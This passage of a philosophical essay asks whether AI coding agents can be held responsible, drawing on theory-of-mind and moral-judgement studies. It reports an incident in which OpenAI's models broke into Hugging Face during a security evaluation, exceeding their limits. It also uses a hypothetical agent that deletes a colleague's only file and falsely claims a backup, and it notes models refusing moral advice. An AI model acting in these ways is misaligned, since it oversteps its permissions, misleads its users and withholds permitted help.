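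This helps explain why it can make sense to hold people responsible before they fully merit it. Suppose a mother asks her four-year-old why he took his sister's biscuit. She doesn't accept "I wanted it", and she tells him to say sorry. He may only half understand, but she is treating him as someone who could have considered his sister, and next time he may consider her first. Tollefsen calls such attributions "proleptic", meaning that they help bring about the characteristics they attribute. Frith and Metzinger used a similar observation about children to explain the experience of responsibility, whereas here it explains the ability to act responsibly.

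McGeer herself says that the level of ability someone needs to begin with is only vaguely specified. A newborn is presumably below that level and the four-year-old above it, but this doesn't tell us where to place a machine.

Sensitivity to resentment must also involve more than changing one's behaviour when others are displeased. A dog may stop stealing food because its owner shouts, but it doesn't offer an excuse and wait to see whether the owner accepts it. A child who gives an excuse and hears why it won't do remembers the exchange and may act differently next time. Most language models give excuses in use but change lastingly only in training. Experiments on correcting AI systems and giving them reasons could test whether combining excuse-giving with lasting change would teach a model anything more.

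Her argument about fairness may not persuade someone who thinks that people deserve blame only if they are the ultimate source of what they do. Such a person can agree that blame makes people more responsible and still deny that they deserve it. This objection matters less for AI, because a developer deciding whether to reprimand a coding agent will mostly want to know whether the reprimand works.

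### Labels and laws that change what they describe

The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki's mindshaping hypothesis is a related view about how human social life evolved. According to Curry's *How scientific psychology shapes minds*, the hypothesis gives a central role to practices that make people's minds more alike, including teaching, storytelling and enforcing norms. It treats the full ability to attribute beliefs and desires as a late and rather specialised part of human social cognition.

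Curry argues that scientific classifications shape minds too, building on the philosopher Ian Hacking's work on how people respond to the way others classify them. One of Curry's examples is IQ. During the twentieth century, armies, universities and businesses used IQ tests to select people, and the public increasingly thought of intelligence as whatever the tests measured. Over the same period, each generation in post-industrial countries scored higher than the last. Curry thinks scores rose partly because people had come to value the abilities the tests measured and worked to improve them. Better schooling and nutrition could also explain much of the rise, so the rise is only weak evidence that the classification changed people.

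A legal case against a company, rather than a human being, provides clearer evidence. Tollefsen describes the prosecution of the Bank of New England for knowingly failing to report cash transfers of more than $10,000. Three tellers had each cashed cheques for the same customer. Each amount was below the limit, but together they exceeded it. The tellers' supervisor knew the reporting rule but not the transactions. The employees were acquitted because none of them knew both the rule and the facts, but the court convicted the bank on the grounds that a company has the collective knowledge of its employees.

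No individual had known that the total was over the limit. After the ruling, banks changed how they worked, and most now use software to track deposits and identify the ones they must report. Tollefsen takes this as an example of people shaping an institution by attributing mental states to it. The court treated the bank as if it had put the facts together, which gave banks a reason to start doing so.

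The case shows that holding a non-human entity to account can change it. But the change depended on people who already understood responsibility. Managers could read the ruling, see what the courts would expect of them and buy the software. AI systems can change in a similar way. If enough users blame a coding agent for deleting files, the company that makes it may retrain it. The agent's behaviour would improve, but the company, not the agent, would have responded to the blame.

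### Whether language models lack normative attitudes

In a paper listed in the online directory PhilPeople, Zawidzki and Rémi Tison apply this approach to language models. They argue that the models still fall short of people in social cognition, which is understanding others, and in metacognition. They attribute many of these failings to the models' lack of the normative attitudes that people need to distinguish correct from incorrect thoughts and behaviour, and to regulate themselves and others accordingly. When we say that someone thought the file was a spare copy, for example, we may be justifying what he did as well as explaining it.

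They add that developers haven't given the models such attitudes because of ethical and political concerns, not because of a technical obstacle. A system with such attitudes would be entitled to something like the normative status of a person, which conflicts with using it as a tool.

The claim that the models fall short needs some qualification. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026) tested five models on questions about nested mental states, such as what one character thinks another believes about a third. GPT-4, now an old model, did about as well as adults overall and better on the most deeply nested questions. Earlier, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) traced a poor result by GPT models to extreme caution about committing to a conclusion rather than a failure to infer what someone believed.

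Zawidzki and Tison could accept these results, because such questions test whether a model can detect mental states. The regulative view predicts that models will have more trouble with calling people to account. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) bears more directly on this prediction, since it compared people's and models' judgements about how observers respond when someone breaks a social norm. People preferred restraint, and in most situations their most common response was to do nothing. The models predicted more punishment and intervention. Their judgements also linked anger, contempt and disgust more closely than people's did.

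A model with this picture has learned that people call one another to account, but not how often they let things go. That may be because people write about confrontations and rarely record when they said nothing. If so, the error comes from gaps in the written record, and a model could make it with or without normative attitudes of its own.

The best support for Zawidzki and Tison comes from cases where norms conflict. Suppose a developer tells the coding agent to keep the disk clear and never to delete other people's work, and the disk then fills up with other people's work. An assistant who took both instructions seriously would notice the conflict and either find a way around it or ask what to do. *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment* (2025) argues that language models have no robust ability to detect and rationally resolve such conflicts, which makes them easy to manipulate.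 It found the same weakness in the reasoning models then available.

That is what we would expect if the models follow norms without holding them, but it could have other explanations. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, also describes inconsistent reasoning about norms and connects it with learning from text alone instead of from experience. It traces the models' remaining difficulties in understanding other minds to their architecture, training and lack of a body. There is disagreement about how serious the failings are. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current models are much closer to some aspects of moral competence than most people believe. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* reports that metacognition sometimes appears quite similar in people and models.

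There is good evidence for some of the failings but not yet for the proposed cause. To test the cause, researchers would need to study regulation itself. They could give a coding agent an invented rule, such as never renaming a file that another agent has opened, and let it watch another agent break the rule. Suppose the first agent objected, withdrew its objection when it heard a good excuse, and later stopped itself from making the same mistake. It would be hard to say which normative attitude that agent lacked. Zawidzki and Tison might answer that it was still only complying, but they would then have to say what people do beyond this when they regulate themselves.

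### Whether the obstacle is ethical or technical

The second half of their argument concerns what engineers could build and why they haven't built it. The claim about engineers' motives is hard to reconcile with current research, because some researchers are openly trying to improve how language models handle norms. *Reading the Room* (2026) studies normative competence in language models using invented norms and multiple-choice reasoning questions. According to its ethics statement, models skilled at picking up unspoken conventions could make manipulation and deceptive conformity easier. The statement doesn't mention the possibility that such models would deserve a different status.

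*Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, a 2024 proposal for building language-model agents that reason about norms, takes a similar approach. It lists privacy, transparency and bias among its ethical concerns. It also predicts that teaching the models to reason about norms as well as people do will take substantial effort, which suggests that the obstacle was at least partly technical. The Cosmos Institute essay is more optimistic, claiming that realistic methods exist for improving the models' moral competence. If those methods work, the technical obstacle may be shrinking, but the essay is also further evidence that researchers are not avoiding this work.

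Zawidzki and Tison could reply that these projects aim at competence with norms, which a system can have without holding anyone to them. The projects would then not count against their claim. But to support their claim about developers' motives, they would need evidence that developers knew how to produce normative attitudes and chose not to because of the status that would follow.

Dorsch (2025), in *Mindshaping and AI*, recommends holding back for a reason of this kind. He argues that a social robot shaped by human norms could learn to regulate itself by them and so meet criteria for moral and legal personhood. We would then owe it care, which would leave less for people, animals and the environment, and we are already failing to meet our obligations to them. His argument shows that the concern is serious, but a philosopher's advice isn't evidence of why developers have built the systems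 they have.

Normative attitudes also probably would not make a system less useful as a tool. Many developers would want a coding agent to object when they tell it to delete the only copy of a colleague's results. By objecting, the agent would hold its user to a norm, which would make it more useful.

The conflict is clearer if the system could also make claims on its own behalf. Some legal scholars have been uncomfortable ruling this out. *Tool or Colleague?*, which argues against personhood for AI, reports that Lawrence Solum felt that denying AI personhood was like slave owners denying rights to slaves, although he eventually rejected the comparison.

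But we can hold something to account without owing it what we owe a person. American law has treated companies as legal persons since the nineteenth century, and courts fine them for what they knew and did. Their owners still use them to make money, and can sell them or close them down without wronging them. An AI system could in principle be in a similar position. Holding it to account would conflict with using it as a tool only if it also had interests that its users were obliged to respect.

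## The view that a written record of human talk is enough

McGeer and Zawidzki think people learn the norms of action by answering to one another. On a rival view, a system can learn what an intention is, and what difference it makes, just by learning to predict the written record of such exchanges.

A child who hears "I want the jam" also sees her father reach for the jar, whereas a language model gets only the sentence. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model can still learn a good deal from text about the people who wrote it, because their aims affect what they write and a model that picks up on those aims predicts the text better.

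### Why predicting text favours a model of the writer

Andreas borrows a standard account of agency from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People have beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be, and they form intentions to bring about what they want. Some of these are intentions to tell other people something. A writer therefore starts with certain beliefs and desires, forms an intention that fits them, and chooses words to carry it out. The model is trained only on the words, which come from millions of writers who disagree with one another.

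But the words so far are evidence about the writer's intention, and the intention is evidence about the next word. The two combine as follows, where the sum runs over every intention the writer might have:

p(next word | words so far) = Σ p(next word | *I*, words so far) × p(*I* | words so far)

Working out the two parts separately is one good way for a predictor to get the answer right, though it isn't required. Andreas imagines a text that is about to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few writers believe this, so the model cannot rely on examples of the argument in its training data. To continue the text plausibly, it has to infer something about what else such a person would believe.

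Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. Each article listed ten propositions by a single author, without identifying the author's type. He trained a small network to predict 10,000 of these articles. He could then identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity halfway through a new article. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of what it generated fitted that type.

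The second result matters more than the first. Changing the network's information about the author changed what the network wrote, which suggests that it uses this information rather than merely containing it.

Andreas describes similar findings in networks that learned from real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. The activity of a single unit showed with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer's rating was high or low, although the training data did not include ratings. Forcing the unit's activity up or down made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. Li and colleagues edited a model's representation of a beaker in a laboratory protocol so that the beaker counted as empty, and the model then never generated an instruction to pour it out.

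Liking a pair of trousers is very different from having an aim that one could give in answer to the question "Why?", and Andreas acknowledges that these experiments reveal only narrow slices of belief and intention. He also denies that the network as a whole intends to communicate anything, since it will write as any of the authors in its training data, but he claims that it can represent the intentions of the people it imitates or describes.

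### One harm in two stories

Tom washes his flatmate Ines's wool jumper at ninety degrees, and it shrinks. In one version of the story, they had argued the night before, and Tom read the label before he turned the dial. In the other, the jumper had slid to the back of the drum, and Tom thought he was washing only towels. In both versions, Ines holds up the jumper and asks, "Why did you do that?"

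Suppose that the two kinds of story are equally common, and that Tom says he didn't know it was in there in 10% of stories like the first, the deliberate act, and 80% of stories like the second, the accident. A predictor that ignores the difference does best by giving this reply a probability of 0.45 every time. If we count only whether Tom gives this reply or another one, that predictor's average penalty on the −log *p* scale is about 0.69. A predictor that distinguishes the stories has an average penalty of 0.33 on the deliberate act and 0.50 on the accident, or 0.41 overall. Training reduces this penalty, so it favours changes that help the network tell the stories apart.

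The same information helps predict what happens later in the story. If Tom shrank the jumper by accident, he will probably offer to buy a new one, and Ines will be cross for an evening. If he did it on purpose, he may lie and say "I didn't know it was in there", the same words an innocent Tom would use as an excuse. To predict what happens when Ines finds out that he had read the label, the model has to keep track of what Tom wanted, what he knew, and what Ines believes he knew. It also has to track which description of the act fits his aim, since in the accident story Tom intentionally washed the towels but did not intentionally shrink the jumper.

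None of this guarantees that the network will learn the concept. It could get much of the benefit from a shortcut, such as expecting spite whenever a story mentions an argument. This would fail when two people argue and the jumper then ends up in the machine by accident. Because there are endlessly many signs of what someone is trying to do, a single representation of Tom's aim would be more compact than a separate rule for each sign. This is a good reason to expect training on enough text to favour such a representation, though only tests can show whether it has.

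### Intelligence as dialogue

The social view and the view that text is enough may be less opposed than they seem. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Agüera y Arcas (2022) holds that much of intelligence is "inherently dialogic", meaning that it depends on people modelling one another in conversation. But he also suggests that learning complex sequences, together with social interaction, may be enough to produce intelligence.

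His examples come from conversations with LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. Google had trained it to give sensible and specific answers, so when he asked for its favourite island, it named Crete, although it had never visited any island. When he asked whether it preferred another island, it named Crete again. He thinks this sort of consistency explains why dialogue requires people to model one another. A listener who has formed a picture of the speaker will notice a contradiction, so the speaker has to keep track of that picture.

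Agüera y Arcas extends this to writers working alone. A novelist keeps asking what the reader already knows and what will surprise or bore her, so the finished novel is the result of a long imagined conversation. If he is right, a model trained only on text still learns from real or imagined exchanges in which people chose their words with a listener in mind. This weakens the contrast between reading and conversation but doesn't remove it, because nobody in those exchanges was objecting to anything the model had done.

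Drawing on the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, he also suggests that we interpret ourselves with the same abilities we use to interpret others. We need to because we are as unaware of most of what happens in our own brains as we are of what happens in other people's. This resembles Frith's claim that we infer our own agency. The suggestion would explain how a system that had learned about intention from stories about others could come to apply the concept to itself, but it does not show whether any existing system does.

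He argues that we should drop the idea of fake understanding because nobody can say how to distinguish it from real understanding. This goes too far, since a teacher can tell whether a pupil has memorised the answers by asking a new question, without settling anything about the pupil's inner life. In one of his demonstrations, Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer, Bob secretly hides them under a cushion, and LaMDA correctly predicts that Alice will look in the drawer. Psychologists have published many stories with this plot, so LaMDA could have got the answer right by recognising it.

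### Tracking what other people believe

The story about Alice is a false-belief task. Psychologists use such tasks to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. The tasks are relevant to intention because understanding someone's aim often requires knowing what they mistakenly believe, as when Tom thinks he is washing only towels.

Recent models do well on the standard theory of mind tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which all write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. Every model got full marks on stories about what one character believes, and all but Grok-3-mini did so on stories about what one character thinks another believes.

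The researchers also used the Strange Stories test, which asks why characters say things that are not literally true. GPT-5 answered and justified every question correctly. Claude and Grok-3-mini misinterpreted a story in which a boy bursts a bag of flour while cleaning the kitchen, and his father walks in and remarks on how clean everything is. Both models considered sarcasm but decided that the father had not noticed the mess.

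The same study found that this ability breaks down on new stories that slightly change a false-belief task so that the usual answer is wrong. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves the room, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu returns, he should see the flower straight away, because it is on the suitcase, not inside it. No model got this right. None fully solved the versions with a transparent container either, although GPT-5 got partial credit on them.

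De Haan and colleagues suggest that these changes are trivial only for someone who can picture the scene. That may be part of the explanation, but Claude's summary of its reasoning suggests another. Claude described the flower story as a classic false-belief task and gave the classic answer. The text included the word "on", and the model did not need a picture to infer that people can see things on top of a suitcase. However, such summaries do not always reveal what produced an answer, and the paper gives no human scores for the altered stories.

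In another altered story, Jake himself puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "shoes." With its reasoning off, Claude said that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, Claude corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had packed the box. The researchers conclude that training in reasoning mostly makes models more reliable at using an ability they already have. The follow-up question may also have hinted that the first answer was wrong.

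Researchers have known about this kind of failure since 2023. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new false-belief tasks, to rule out memorised answers, and found that GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds. Tomer Ullman then showed that GPT-3.5 passed a task about a mislabelled bag of popcorn but failed when the bag was transparent. Models have since become much harder to fool, but they still fail the task when the container is transparent.

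The results also depend heavily on the model's generation. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured the curse of knowledge, the tendency to let what we know affect our judgement of what someone else thinks. In its story, a character believes an object is in a blue container when it is really in a red one. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% that she would look in the blue container, whatever the model had been told about the object's location. GPT-4o-mini gave between 12% and 35%, apparently because it was answering where the object might be.

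In all these tasks, the model is a bystander. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) instead required models to plan actions that would give other characters particular beliefs. Six models and a group of people each attempted 600 tasks. The newest generation of models did better than the people. The models were worse at producing false beliefs than true ones, though the gap was much smaller for GPT-5.

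Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play games against an adaptive opponent. In one game, the models and people played an employee deciding whether to work or shirk, while an algorithm that anticipated the employee's expectations played an employer deciding whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted how deeply it reasoned to suit the opponent and did better than people.

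The employer game also shows that a good score can be misleading. Older models earned more when the prompt told them to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. Average earnings rose from 18.0 to 25.1 for DeepSeek and from 14.2 to 22.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Yet DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, so the instruction helped for some reason other than accurate prediction. GPT-4.1, by contrast, predicted the employer's move better than chance and earned about as much as people.

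These results make it hard to deny that recent models can work out what someone believes in many new situations. The failures with visible objects suggest that the models sometimes respond to a problem's familiar form instead of its content. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better on these cases too.

### Accidents, side effects and blame

Judging an action requires more than knowing what the agent believed. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses several psychological theories of blame, including one by Bertram Malle and colleagues. In their theory, people first ask whether someone caused a harm and then whether he did so intentionally. If so, they consider his reasons, and if not, they consider whether he should and could have prevented it. Tom may therefore deserve some blame for the accident if he ought to have checked the drum.

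Few studies give current models matched pairs of intended and accidental harms, so the evidence comes from related tasks. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested models on cases of patients whose behaviour had contributed to their illness. The models' judgements of responsibility were similar to people's, but the models would not base decisions about care on those judgements. Models without built-in reasoning also assigned noticeably less responsibility than people on some questions. The paper suggests that models will identify the cause of an illness but tend to avoid assigning blame for it.

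That reluctance may come from safety training, like the caution that made GPT-4 score below its ability on questions about faux pas in tests of theory of mind. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2024 that Llama 2 did better than people on the same questions, but its score overstated its ability because the right answer to whether the speaker knew she was being insulting was always "No".

Moral dilemmas pose the same problem. Himmelreich's *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examined a finding that GPT-4o rarely favours sacrificing one person to save several, and found that the model had been refusing to give advice. When Himmelreich asked whether the sacrifice was morally permissible instead of asking "Should I…?", 99% of the model's answers favoured it.

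Models respond to how someone causes a harm as well as to how bad it is. *CORDA* (2026) gave models an order of moral priorities to follow in a series of dilemmas. They followed it more readily when this meant diverting harm with a lever than when it meant harming someone more directly in a transplant case. People draw a similar distinction. But a model that has learned to avoid text resembling violence would show the same pattern without judging anyone's intentions, and the paper favours an explanation of this kind.

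The side-effect effect, also called the Knobe effect after the philosopher Joshua Knobe, provides a more direct test of the concept of intention. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful, even when the agent didn't care about it either way. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested language models for it with 80 stories, half with harmful side effects and half with good ones. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 how intentionally he killed them.

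The researchers compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. They ran each model 283 times and subtracted the average rating for good side effects from the average for harmful ones.

| Model | Gap in the base version | Gap after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
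| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

An earlier study found a gap of 3.15 among 22 people who rated 20 of the stories. The largest model therefore exaggerates the human tendency, much as the models in a study of norm violations predicted more punishment than people did.

These results pose a problem for the view that the written record is enough. The record presumably reflects how people talk about side effects, yet the base models, which had learned from little else, hardly showed the effect. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that base models pick up the asymmetry in a latent form and that further training brings it out. Base models may also be bad at answering questionnaires. Most of their average ratings lay between about 3.5 and 5.6 for both kinds of story, as we would expect if they did not treat the text as a question requiring a considered answer. In any case,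 further training also uses a great deal of written material, so the results do not show that a model has to take part in exchanges to acquire the effect.

It is not obvious whether a model should show the effect. Bill's aim was to meet the deadline. If an intention is the aim with which someone acts, he did not kill the babies intentionally, however much he deserves blame for their deaths. Raimondi and colleagues therefore call the effect a bias, but Knobe has argued that moral considerations are part of how we ordinarily understand intentional action. A model that shows the effect has learned something about how people apply the word "intentionally". To find out whether it also grasps the difference between an aim and a side effect, we would have to ask it other questions, such as whether Bill would have been disappointed if the babies had survived.

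### Whether models only repeat familiar verdicts

The main objection to all this evidence is that people have already published their verdicts on cases like these, so a model could reproduce those verdicts from its training data without grasping the concepts behind them. Two of the critics IEEE Spectrum interviewed in 2024 had raised this sort of worry about tests of theory of mind, and one of them, Natalie Shapira, asked whether the models had memorised the answers.

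*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) supports the objection with an experiment. Models agreed closely with people about 30 published moral scenarios, but the agreement dropped when the researchers changed the wording in ways that altered the meaning. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two campaigns about the same. The paper concludes that models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning.

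This is a serious failure, because anyone who grasps responsibility should notice the difference between "rightfully" and "wrongfully" here. It also helps explain why earlier results were mixed. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight psychological studies on four models and found that the models matched people better in some studies than in others.

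Changes that should matter less can also alter a model's verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models narrators' accounts of conflicts, then altered details or added appeals to sympathy. Verdicts that originally blamed the other person changed in 8.9% of cases, while verdicts that nobody was at fault changed in 54.0%. This instability is worrying because many accidents fall into the second group. But some of the changes introduced relevant information, and people probably also waver more when nobody is clearly to blame.

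Some of the models' responses followed a pattern. The models tended to blame narrators more when they criticised themselves, but narrators who tried to justify themselves were not blamed less and were sometimes blamed more. This could be a sensible reading of people's motives, because an admission against the speaker's own interest is more believable than a self-serving excuse. It could equally be a habit learned from online discussions, and the verdicts alone are not enough to determine which.

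Someone who thinks the record is enough can reply that models also succeed when familiar wording points to the wrong answer. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described invented languages to several models without giving any examples. The rules combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so the most familiar continuation was often wrong. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most models followed most of the rules. Some produced translations that exactly matched a complex answer key. The models could not have done this by relying on which words usually occur together.

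Zimmerman and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. It refutes the claim that language models can only recombine surface patterns, but it does not show that a model does more than that when it judges Tom. The researchers also stress that familiar patterns still strongly constrain what models write. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model may be able to follow the meaning of a text and still fall back on familiar wording, as Claude seems to have done with the flower.

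Looking inside a model could help settle which of these is happening in a given case. If the model has only memorised that Tom is to blame, editing its representation of what Tom knew should not change what it writes in any systematic way. If it uses that representation, the edit should change whether it blames Tom, what excuse it expects him to give and how it expects Ines to react. The beaker experiment had this structure, since changing one represented fact changed which actions made sense.

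Raimondi and colleagues tried something similar with the side-effect effect. They replaced a trained model's internal activity at one layer with that of its base version, and at the best choice of layer the gap almost disappeared. They conclude that a small set of layers produces the effect. But the activity at any layer depends on all the layers before it, so replacing it amounts to running the base model up to that layer and the trained model after it. The result shows that the effect depends on the trained model's early and middle layers, but not that one layer contains it. It also does not show whether the model represents Bill's aim separately from the harm he caused.

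A better experiment would vary the aim independently of its familiar signs. In some stories an argument would precede a real accident, and in others a cheerful friend would do the damage on purpose. Researchers would look for internal activity that tracked the aim in both kinds of story, change it, and see whether the verdict and the expected excuses changed together. If they did, the objection that the model was repeating familiar verdicts would have little support.

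### Judging others and judging oneself

A model that passed this test would grasp the concept of intention as it applies to other people. It could tell Tom's accident from his revenge, draw the right conclusions from each, and correct Ines if she confused them. The written record would have been enough to teach it that much, without anyone ever demanding an explanation from it.

It would still be unclear whether the model could apply the concept to itself as well as to others. Agüera y Arcas expects the two abilities to go together, at least in creatures like us, but they may not in language models, as *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) argues. A story usually states what a character wanted and knew, or gives enough clues to work it out. When a developer asks a coding agent why it deleted a file, the agent has no narrator's account to rely on.

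Like Anscombe's detective, the agent could interpret a log of anyone's actions, and it could interpret the log of its own commands in the same way, as if someone else had issued them. Interpreting the log correctly would therefore not show that the agent recognised the deletion as its own.

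## The view that responsibility is a standing within a practice

According to a third view, responsibility is a standing that people have within a shared practice, so recognising the deletion as its own would still not make the coding agent responsible for it. An actor who says "I'll pay you back on Friday" on stage owes nobody any money. He is able to make promises, and he might say the same words to a friend, but nobody in the theatre holds him to them.

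Philosophers who apply this view to language models often start from Robert Brandom's account of what people do when they talk.

### Commitments, entitlements and keeping score

Brandom describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. In this game, as Fenoglio (2026) explains in *Asymmetric Communication*, a speaker who asserts something commits herself to it. She is entitled to that commitment if she can support it with good enough reasons. Participants keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. Understanding a claim means knowing what follows from it and what would justify it.

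Claims also rule each other out. Someone who says that a file was the only copy can't then say that there is another copy on the server. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held that words describe things only because of such connections, and that without them a word would merely label things (Sambrotta, 2023, *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*).

Suppose the developer asks the coding agent why it deleted the file, and it answers, "Because the disk was full." If we treat this answer as a move in the game, the agent commits itself to at least four claims by saying "because."

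| What the agent commits itself to | A possible challenge | What follows if the challenge succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The disk was full | The developer finds a reading that shows plenty of free space | The agent has to withdraw its explanation |
| Deleting this file would free space on that disk | The colleague points out that the file was on another disk | The agent can say that it thought otherwise, but has to explain why |
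| A full disk is a good enough reason to delete a file without asking | The colleague objects that the agent had not checked what the file contained | The agent has to give a further reason or admit that it should not have deleted the file |
| The agent deleted the file for this reason | An engineer repeats the task with an empty disk, and the agent deletes the file again | The full disk was a reason to delete the file, but not the agent's reason |

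The developer asked the question, but the colleague and the engineer can challenge the answer too. A successful challenge also affects people who repeated the claim. If the developer told her manager that the disk was full, she took on the commitment herself and has to withdraw it, but she has nothing to withdraw if she only reported what the agent had said.

In a conversation between people, each keeps score on the other. If the developer had said an hour earlier that nothing in that folder mattered, the agent could remind her of it, and she would have to explain herself. A coding agent can easily produce such a reminder, but Fenoglio denies that this would amount to keeping score.

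### Conversations in which only one side answers

Fenoglio argues that exchanges between people and language models are one-sided in three respects. Only the person who receives an output enforces standards of correctness. Only humans are accountable for what happens when someone acts on it. The output has standing only because humans take it up, so a reply nobody reads has none.

Fenoglio applies this to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The models were pursuing a narrow goal by a route their designers hadn't foreseen, and they exceeded their limits before anyone stopped them. Fenoglio accepts that people can lose control of a system that acts faster than they can supervise it. But he thinks people remained accountable, because they had set the goal and the permissions, and human institutions answered for the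 breach.

He holds that the three conditions apply however capable a model becomes, and that greater fluency only makes them easier to forget. Even an accurate report of its own internal states would not give a model standing, because taking on a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements. He writes that "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion", and says he intends this result. He leaves open whether future institutions could put artificial systems in such a position, and rules out only that a machine could reach it by its own efforts.

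Fenoglio's definition settles part of what looked like an empirical question, because it means that no test result could by itself make the coding agent responsible. In England, the police can charge a child with a crime from her tenth birthday. Nobody would find any difference between her abilities that day and the day before, so her new standing is not itself an ability. But lawmakers chose an age because age is a rough guide to what children understand and can control. People need reasons to grant a standing, and many of those reasons concern what the candidate can do. The definition therefore leaves open which test results would give people good reason to treat the coding agent as responsible.

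Fenoglio's argument depends mostly on the second of his three conditions, that only people are accountable. The third seems to apply to people as well, since a letter of complaint that nobody opens has no effect on what anyone owes the writer. The first is doubtful as a description of current practice, because coding agents test their users' code and tell them it is wrong, and developers use models to judge other models' answers. Fenoglio replies that machine exchanges have a standing only if people interpret them at some later stage, but that reply relies on the second condition again.

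His definition doesn't support his further claim that a model trained on human feedback has not internalised the reasons behind people's preferences, because it has nowhere to hold them. That claim is about how the network works, and facts about who holds whom to account can't establish it. The experiments Andreas described are better evidence, and they suggest that networks can at least use information about what a writer believes.

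### Whose word it is

The second condition has an awkward consequence when an agent misleads its user. Suppose the agent had falsely told the developer that it had backed up the file, and she relied on this. If a human assistant had said this, she could complain that he had misled her. On Fenoglio's account, accountability belongs to whoever endorsed and deployed the output. That may well be the developer herself, in which case she would have nobody to complain to.

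*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that this kind of gap differs from more familiar ones because it is directed. Speech acts, things we do by speaking, such as promising or asserting, create commitments between particular parties. A common solution treats the chatbot as a proxy that speaks for someone else, perhaps its maker, but the paper argues that this doesn't close the gap. In the example, nobody at the company that made the agent knew that the file existed, let alone told anyone that it was safe. The paper concludes that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't really speak or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility.

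A court could make the company pay for every false statement its agent makes, even those nobody authorised, much as the law can make owners pay for damage their animals do. This would compensate the developer, but it would not identify anyone who had given her their word.

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann takes the first option, at least for now. He argued in 2024 that language models have no intentions, so they cannot act and therefore cannot perform speech acts. He holds that they lack intentions because they are artefacts, and a mechanism has no goals of its own, whereas even a very simple organism works to maintain itself. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by arguing that the models cannot learn or understand causal relations and so cannot understand minds. That argument depends on what models can do, and the recent results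 on tracking other people's beliefs make it harder to defend.

Neither argument is about standing. Gubelmann's implies that people could not turn a present-day model into a speaker just by agreeing to treat it as one, while Fenoglio's implies that nothing could do so unless people treated it differently.

*AI assertion* combines the two approaches. It holds that an entity makes assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing something and those it deals with can sanction it. Models that have only learned to predict text fail the first requirement. The second concerns standing, but we can investigate whether a system meets it. The developer can give the agent's answer a low rating or take away the agent's permission to delete files. Whether either of these is a sanction, or only an adjustment to a tool, depends on how a sanction must affect its recipient.

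### Learning a rule by being held to it

Sambrotta thinks that without sanctions there would be no understanding either. He starts with *Nature* and several editors' organisations, which reject ChatGPT as an author because it "cannot take responsibility" for its output, but accept that it might still make real contributions to science. He argues that these two positions are inconsistent, because a system has to understand what it is saying in order to contribute. He equates understanding with mastering the rules about what follows from what.

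Like McGeer, Sambrotta distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving as it requires. He argues that following a rule can't consist in consulting a statement of it in one's head or in a computer's memory. One can consult a statement correctly or incorrectly, so doing that would require another rule, which one would also have to consult, and so on without end. Sambrotta takes this argument from Wittgenstein and concludes that nothing inside a machine could amount to following a rule. He thinks people follow rules because they belong to communities whose members correct them and hold them to account, and that a language model could learn to do the same only if we could demand answers from it, tell it that it had done wrong, and reward or punish it.

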